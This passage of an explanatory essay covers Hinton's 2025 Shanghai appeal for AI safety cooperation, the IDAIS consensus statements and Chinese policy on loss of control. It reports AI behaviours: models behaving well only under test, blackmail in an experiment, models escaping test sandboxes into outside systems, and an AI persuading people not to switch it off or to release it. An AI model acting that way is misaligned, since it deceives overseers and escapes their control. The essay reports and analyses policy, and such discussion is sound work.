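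They were also fairly confident about shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or common standards for protecting a model's weights from theft, because these mostly contain what both sides already know. They considered shared infrastructure harder, because computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. They considered evaluations harder too, partly because a serious test of whether AI could attack a country's power grid may require details of the grid. The difficulty varies within each area, though. For example, rivals could test models for false or biased answers without revealing much.

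The four areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated do not include training AI to be benevolent, the area Hinton cared about most. The main training method they discuss is their example of safety work that leaks capability. However, they say a country could share a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying or improving itself without permission, provided the technique revealed no commercial or military secrets. This is close to Hinton's view but adds an important condition. Hinton's plan for separate national research also avoids some of the danger of sabotage, because no country gets access to another's systems.

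Later work is more optimistic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas for cooperation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) go further in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, writing that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of the results often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It is encouraging that such direct competitors put their names to it, but it is weaker as independent confirmation because both editions cite Bucknall and colleagues on this point and Yoshua Bengio worked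 on all three documents.

### Would governments use what they received?

The payoff example assumed that a country adopts whatever method it receives. But suppose A's method would slow B's AI down, making B lose 30 points. B gains only 20 from the lower risk, so it doesn't use the method, although the two countries together would gain 40. A country loses little by giving away a safety method that slows its user down, but its rival has less reason to use it. If the loss comes only from falling behind, it disappears when both countries slow down equally. Sharing research can't ensure that by itself, because it also requires a rule and some way to check that everyone is following it.

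Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem inside the industry. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them.

Governments also have to believe in the danger. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, recalls scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely at Hinton's speech, which committed none of them to act, and thinks this apparent consensus "masks a profound paradox" in how the world governs AI. According to RT, Hinton told reporters in Shanghai that cooperation should be relatively easy for "rational" nations but might be "difficult" for the United States under its current administration. RT is a Russian state broadcaster with its own reasons to publish such a remark, but the remark fits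 what Hinton has said about Donald Trump elsewhere.

The administration has since done more than he expected. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). However, the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that month produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which added that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Alerts and testing practices are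 close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues thought relatively safe, but exchanging them falls far short of sharing training methods.

Distrust could limit even this. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks are worthwhile because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Washington, but it could also make Chinese officials wary of the talks. Allies can face barriers too. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that until 11 October 2026 the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute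 early access to models for safety testing.

Hinton was too pessimistic about cyberattacks. He listed them among the subjects on which countries would not cooperate, but the experts in Lim and Kok's report see cybersecurity as a promising place to start. Two governments that hack each other can both fear criminals, or an AI agent that breaks into a bank without anyone's orders. Rival states are unlikely to cooperate on attacks they carry out deliberately, but they have reason to cooperate on dangers that no state controls, which include some cyberattacks.

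### The Cold War comparison

Hinton compared his proposal to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear non-proliferation. The comparison is odd because the superpowers were protecting their own advantage by keeping a technology from other countries, whereas Hinton wants countries to share their methods for making AI benevolent.

Bucknall and colleagues give a better example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The devices didn't make the weapons more powerful, so this safety research was almost entirely separate from capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025)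 also cites the Cold War as proof that rivals can cooperate substantially, and argues that verification and enforcement would make many kinds of cooperation more likely.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make sharing safety methods harder. Engineers can test a lock on a warhead, but an AI model may detect a test and behave well only while it lasts, so a government could not easily tell whether a rival's method worked. Cold War governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, while an AI takeover remains a forecast. The superpowers also owned their warheads, whereas private companies hold most of the knowledge that Hinton wants countries to share. The Cold War shows that hostile governments can share safety technology that already exists, but it is less useful as a guide to inventing it.

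### From sharing research to containing AI

In January 2026, the University of Toronto announced a US$700,000 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support Hinton's work as a global ambassador for AI safety, through the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute. The gift lets him choose the events and conversations where he can do the most good, so it pays for persuasion. The network of research institutes would need far more money. Hinton said at the time that 99 per cent of corporate investment goes into making AI smarter and 1 per cent into safety, which leaves philanthropists to fund most safety work. He had earlier suggested that at least a third of computing resources should go to keeping AI in line with human intentions.

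Hinton's next international appeal had a different aim, containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. He, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries published it as an open letter on 13 October 2026. In several recent incidents, models had escaped badly secured test environments and broken into outside systems. The signatories called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. They also wanted developers to accept independent oversight and, at first, isolate such models from outside networks. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) describes this isolation as cutting the models off from the internet by default.

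In Shanghai, Hinton had asked governments to share knowledge about how to make AI benevolent. The letter concerns what AI can access, whatever its goals, so developers could act on it now, before anyone has learned to make AI benevolent. It also relies much less on goodwill. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement, and the letter's signatories argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes the letter as a call for a regulator, which the Shanghai proposal was not.

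The payoff example helps explain the change. Containment slows developers down, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. A common standard that everyone has to follow removes much of that reason. Incident reports and security standards are also among the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe for rivals to work on together. An international body would still need governments to give it authority. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said days earlier that the bloc's own AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

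Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to human existence. Containment standards are meant to deal with engineering failures, so someone who agreed with LeCun about superintelligence could still support the letter. Hinton's warning about the off switch is a harder problem for the letter, because an AI that could persuade people not to turn it off could presumably persuade them to let it out of isolation too. On Hinton's view, containment can protect people from the models of 2026 and give researchers more time, but they would still have to find a way to make AI benevolent.

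## How did China's scientists, officials and press respond?

Several senior figures in Chinese AI signed a warning much like Hinton's before he gave his keynote. They signed it at the IDAIS meeting of 22 to 25 July. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS series, hosted the meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to IDAIS (2025), the participants included Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, director of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

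### The Shanghai Consensus

The meeting ended with a statement, the Shanghai Consensus, that makes three requests. Developers should have to give assurance that their models are safe, through rigorous tests, deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines, behaviours that no AI system may have, and an international body should coordinate standards and checking. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so developers don't have to add safety afterwards.

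Most of the Shanghai Consensus repeated earlier IDAIS statements. Participants at the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, called for global action on unacceptable risks. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September, they asked for safety assurance and research on verification. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) is therefore wrong to describe the Shanghai Consensus as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

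Concordia AI pointed out that the signatories now described the danger as present, whereas earlier statements had placed it largely in the future. They wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples. The claim about propensity is bolder, since experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test are better evidence of capability than of propensity.

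Jin and Qian reported that Hinton signed with "over 20" experts, and Pandaily put the number of others at 20. The list on the IDAIS site has 32 names, including Hinton's. Some people may have signed later, or reporters may have left out the organisers' staff, three of whom are on the list.

About half of the signatories work in China. Two are from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that helps to set technical standards and evaluate AI, so the warning had supporters close to government. It had fewer in companies. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of Stepfun, was the only signatory from a Chinese developer of large models, whereas the chief executive of Zhipu AI and a head of research at ByteDance had both signed the Beijing statement. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting but isn't listed as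 a signatory, though two of his researchers are.

### Hinton's conversation with Zhou Bowen

Zhou and Hinton talked in public on 26 July at a WAIC session on the frontiers of science. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (zhangxinyue, 2025) is the fullest account. Much of the conversation was about consciousness. Hinton said that chatbots that handle images as well as text are already conscious, and that people deny this because they have a wrong theory of what words like "experience" mean.

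He illustrated the point with aluminium rods. Most people assume that horizontal and vertical are equally common directions. But if someone throws thousands of rods into the air, far more of them will be close to horizontal than close to vertical. (The article has the rods landing this way, which spoils the example, since nearly every rod lies flat once it lands.) There is only one vertical line, whereas a horizontal rod can point in any compass direction. For a rod with a random orientation, the chance of being within 10 degrees of horizontal is

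sin 10° ≈ 0.17,

and the chance of being within 10 degrees of vertical is

1 − cos 10° ≈ 0.015,

so nearly horizontal rods are about 11 times as common. The example does show that people can use everyday words correctly while holding a false belief about them. It doesn't show that they are making such a mistake about consciousness, and Hinton would need a separate argument for that.

In the conversation, Hinton repeated his idea of developing kindness separately from intelligence, but questioned whether methods that make an AI kind would keep working as it became more intelligent. They might fail as Newton's laws do near the speed of light, where physicists need Einstein's. "It may not be true, but it's worth serious research," he said of the idea. If his doubt is justified, countries would have to keep sharing methods as their models improved, rather than relying on one country to solve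 the problem once and hand over the answer. That would require a lasting relationship, and researchers would have to show that each new method worked on models more capable than any before.

Zhou, by contrast, ties safety to capability. Under his "45-degree law", an AI developer should improve both equally, moving along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. He first presented the law at WAIC in 2024. In his 2025 keynote he added a scale of five levels of AI, each with its own safety standard. He thinks a system at the fourth level, which outperforms 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on its own behaviour and correct it as it evolves.

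The law is more a statement of priorities than a measurement, because nobody has a unit of safety that matches a unit of capability. Zhou's laboratory has nonetheless done practical work under it. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from three Shanghai universities attacking mainstream language models with automated tools to find their weaknesses. At WAIC the laboratory released a framework for managing severe risks and a report on tests of 18 leading models against it. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning thresholds for dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. Concordia co-wrote the framework, so its praise of the laboratory isn't quite independent.

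Zhou's laboratory also trained a model, SafeWork-R1, to reason about safety as part of its general reasoning. This approach is hard to reconcile with Hinton's hope of keeping training for safety separate from training for intelligence. If the best way to make a model safe is to improve how it thinks, a country that shares the method also helps other countries make their models somewhat more capable.

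### Yao, Zheng and Yan

Yao gave Jin a reason for concern from his own field, the theory of computation. Computer scientists can often prove that a traditional algorithm will give the right answer for every possible input. Yao said that AI has no such guarantees, and that human-level AI is arriving sooner than people expected. He was still hopeful, and thought people everywhere could live better if governments handled safety well. He also worried about a gap between rich and poor if a few countries or companies controlled the technology. Chinese officials raise that concern far more often than AI takeover.

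Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the more surprising speaker. He had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, on AI in April 2025. In Song and Chen's summary, he divided the history of AI into four stages, from expert systems that apply human-written rules to future systems that work out how to carry out a person's intentions. On his only slide about safety and governance, he argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries and companies rushing to deploy AI would gain a temporary advantage but weaken human oversight.

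Zheng reaches Hinton's conclusion by a different argument, based on how quickly an agent might change rather than on what it would want. According to Concordia, he hadn't spoken publicly on the subject before. Nobody outside the meeting knows whether he told the Politburo the same thing, but if he did, China's leaders heard about loss of control from a Chinese engineer three months before Hinton arrived.

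Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave a much more cheerful speech. He said AI already wrote 70 per cent of his company's code and did 90 per cent of its data analysis, according to another article by zhangxinyue (2025). Yan presented this as good news about productivity, but listeners who had heard Zheng could also have taken it as an early sign of AI helping to build its successors.

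### What the official accounts leave out

Hinton's most important listener was probably Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. They met on 24 July, together with Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. According to the Shanghai government's account, Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and said he wanted to steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The account says the visitors, whom it quotes only as a group, praised Shanghai's progress and hoped for stronger global cooperation.

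During the conference Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The official account of that meeting is a little more specific, quoting Hinton as saying that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control", and Long as saying that China attaches great importance to both development and safety. Neither account records which risks they discussed. Concordia thinks Hinton probably raised risks such as loss of control, since his public speeches at WAIC focused heavily on them, and this is a reasonable guess. But such accounts are written to show harmony, so they would not mention it if an official disagreed with him or promised him something.

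Chang and Hsiao, in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, relay a Financial Times report in which Hinton, citing his discussions in Shanghai, said that many Chinese officials understood the existential risks of AI better than their Western counterparts, partly because of their engineering backgrounds. Hinton is a good judge of whether someone has followed a technical argument, but the officials he met were a poor sample, because they had chosen to meet a famous critic of AI and had good reason to be attentive hosts.

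### A warm welcome

The audience gave Hinton a standing ovation, according to Pandaily. The Chinese press treated him as the star of the conference, but not all of the coverage led with his warning. Song and Chen's report opened with Hinton, but its headline was about AI rebuilding industry, and it introduced him through his account of the history of the two schools of AI research. One Chinese outlet changed his tiger to a lion and reversed the comparison with a three-year-old.

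Pandaily overstated the Shanghai Consensus by describing it as a pledge to collaborate and as evidence that policymakers and scientists were starting to coordinate. No government signed the statement. The signatories were mostly researchers, who could recommend a red line but not enforce it.

The welcome also suited the hosts. *'Marathon at F1 speed'* (2025), an AFP report published by Hürriyet Daily News, described China presenting itself at the conference as a clear alternative to the United States. Hinton, a Nobel laureate from the West, helped make that case, whether he intended to or not, by calling for cooperation three days after Washington had promised to win the race.

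Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award, is a prominent dissenter from Hinton's alarm. He attended the same WAIC session as Hinton and Zhou and returned to Shanghai for another conference in September 2025. There he argued that AI was reaching the limits of what it could learn from human data, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Most machine learning today transfers knowledge that people already have. In the coming "era of experience", AI would keep learning from its own interactions with the world, which Sutton expected to release much more of its potential.

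Hinton had told Zhou almost the same thing, that agents such as robots would learn from their own experience and "eventually learn much more than us". The two men agree on where the technology is going but disagree about whether to fear it. Their disagreement depends on what a system that has learned more than its human teachers will try to do, so better forecasts of capability can't settle it.

Chinese experts have also defended Hinton abroad. The American senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to a public discussion, where someone asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Pekingnology's transcript, Zeng began his answer with "Well, I should agree", apparently meaning that the threat is real. He also referred to a statement on superintelligence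 that he and Xue had both supported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, posted that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

### Policy that was already under way

Premier Li Qiang said in his opening speech at WAIC that people should always control AI. He made three suggestions, which Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarised as making AI accessible to all, innovating together and governing AI jointly. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. The conference then released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals.

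Parts of the plan resemble what Hinton wanted. It calls for more spending on safety research, exchanges of best practice, a system for sharing information about threats, and mutually recognised safety tests. But officials must have drafted it before he spoke, so his keynote can't have caused it. The plan is also weaker than it looks, because WAIC issued it rather than the central government, and it names no body to carry it out.

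Chinese officials had been talking about control for years. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI is an American institute that wants an international agreement to restrain AI, so it has an interest in finding such signals, but the quotations are on the record. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*, from the 2024 WAIC, paired the development of AI with "controllability". Concordia found Li's main messages in 2025 very similar to those in 2024.

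In February 2025, a group of leading Chinese institutions also introduced a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it a significant victory for a group of Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and suggested the coming WAIC as an early test of how seriously China's leaders took those risks. The result was mixed. The association ran the first plenary session on safety in WAIC's history, where Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An official from the main economic planning agency confirmed for the first time that the government had supported the association's creation. Five more companies signed a set of safety commitments, bringing the total to 22. But the commitments were still voluntary, and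 the companies published only generic accounts of how they kept them.

Hinton's visit is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on policy, though he could have helped in a smaller way. The IDAIS scientists presented their statement to senior officials after the meeting, and the Chinese signatories could now point to a Nobel laureate who agreed with them. This fits well with the Carnegie Endowment's account, in which ideas about AI safety spread into China mainly through local experts like Yao and Xue.

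### From Shanghai to London

The participants at the next IDAIS meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on a more immediate danger. In their statement, reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), they predicted that within a year criminals, terrorists and even lone individuals with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They said biological attacks might follow. Near the end, they listed loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, as one of the later risks that the problem of cyberattacks should warn people about.

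The new subject is easier for rival governments, since officials don't need to believe in superintelligence to fear a gang that could shut down hospitals. The requests were also firmer than those made in Shanghai. The declaration calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a release, and to write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders of the series, Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, among the signatories.

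The signatories singled out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers can't recall them after release. They suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data, but admitted that this would only buy time. The request would affect China more than most countries because many of its best-known models are open-weight.

### Xi Jinping on loss of control

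China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote at the next WAIC, held from 17 to 20 July 2026, in his first in-person appearance at the conference. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and, according to the July edition of MIRI's memo, called for measures "to forestall loss of control". The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by Jiemian, likewise commits its supporters to ensuring that AI "always remains under human control".

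The wording matters, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*, because "loss of control" is more specific than "controllability". Chinese policy documents have long used the latter, which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi had used "loss of control" in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies, but this was the first time he was known to have applied it specifically to AI.

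Even so, Arcesati doubts that Xi meant the same thing by human control as Hinton does. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. That could cover a citizen who relies too much on a chatbot as well as an AI that resists being switched off. Xi's warning overlaps with Hinton's, but no public evidence connects the two, and Zheng's briefing is at least as plausible a source for Xi's.

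Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offers a less flattering explanation for the change. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials treated model safety as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and any safety rules China adopts would be in place under either motive.

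The World AI Cooperation Organization, which was still a proposal when Hinton was in Shanghai, was established around the time of the 2026 conference. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over global governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts because those countries can't afford the best American models, but she wants to see many more of them join before calling it a success. Of the three goals that state media announced for the organization in 2025, two were about spreading the benefits of AI and one was about governing it. These goals differ considerably from Hinton's idea of a network of institutes studying how to make AI benevolent.

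China's policy on open-weight models will be a better test of its intentions than the speeches. Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in July, three months after the London signatories warned that such releases are irreversible. Schaefer expects stricter testing before release and tighter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. There have also been reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open models, but Arcesati points out that it could do this to stop its technology from leaking abroad rather than for safety.
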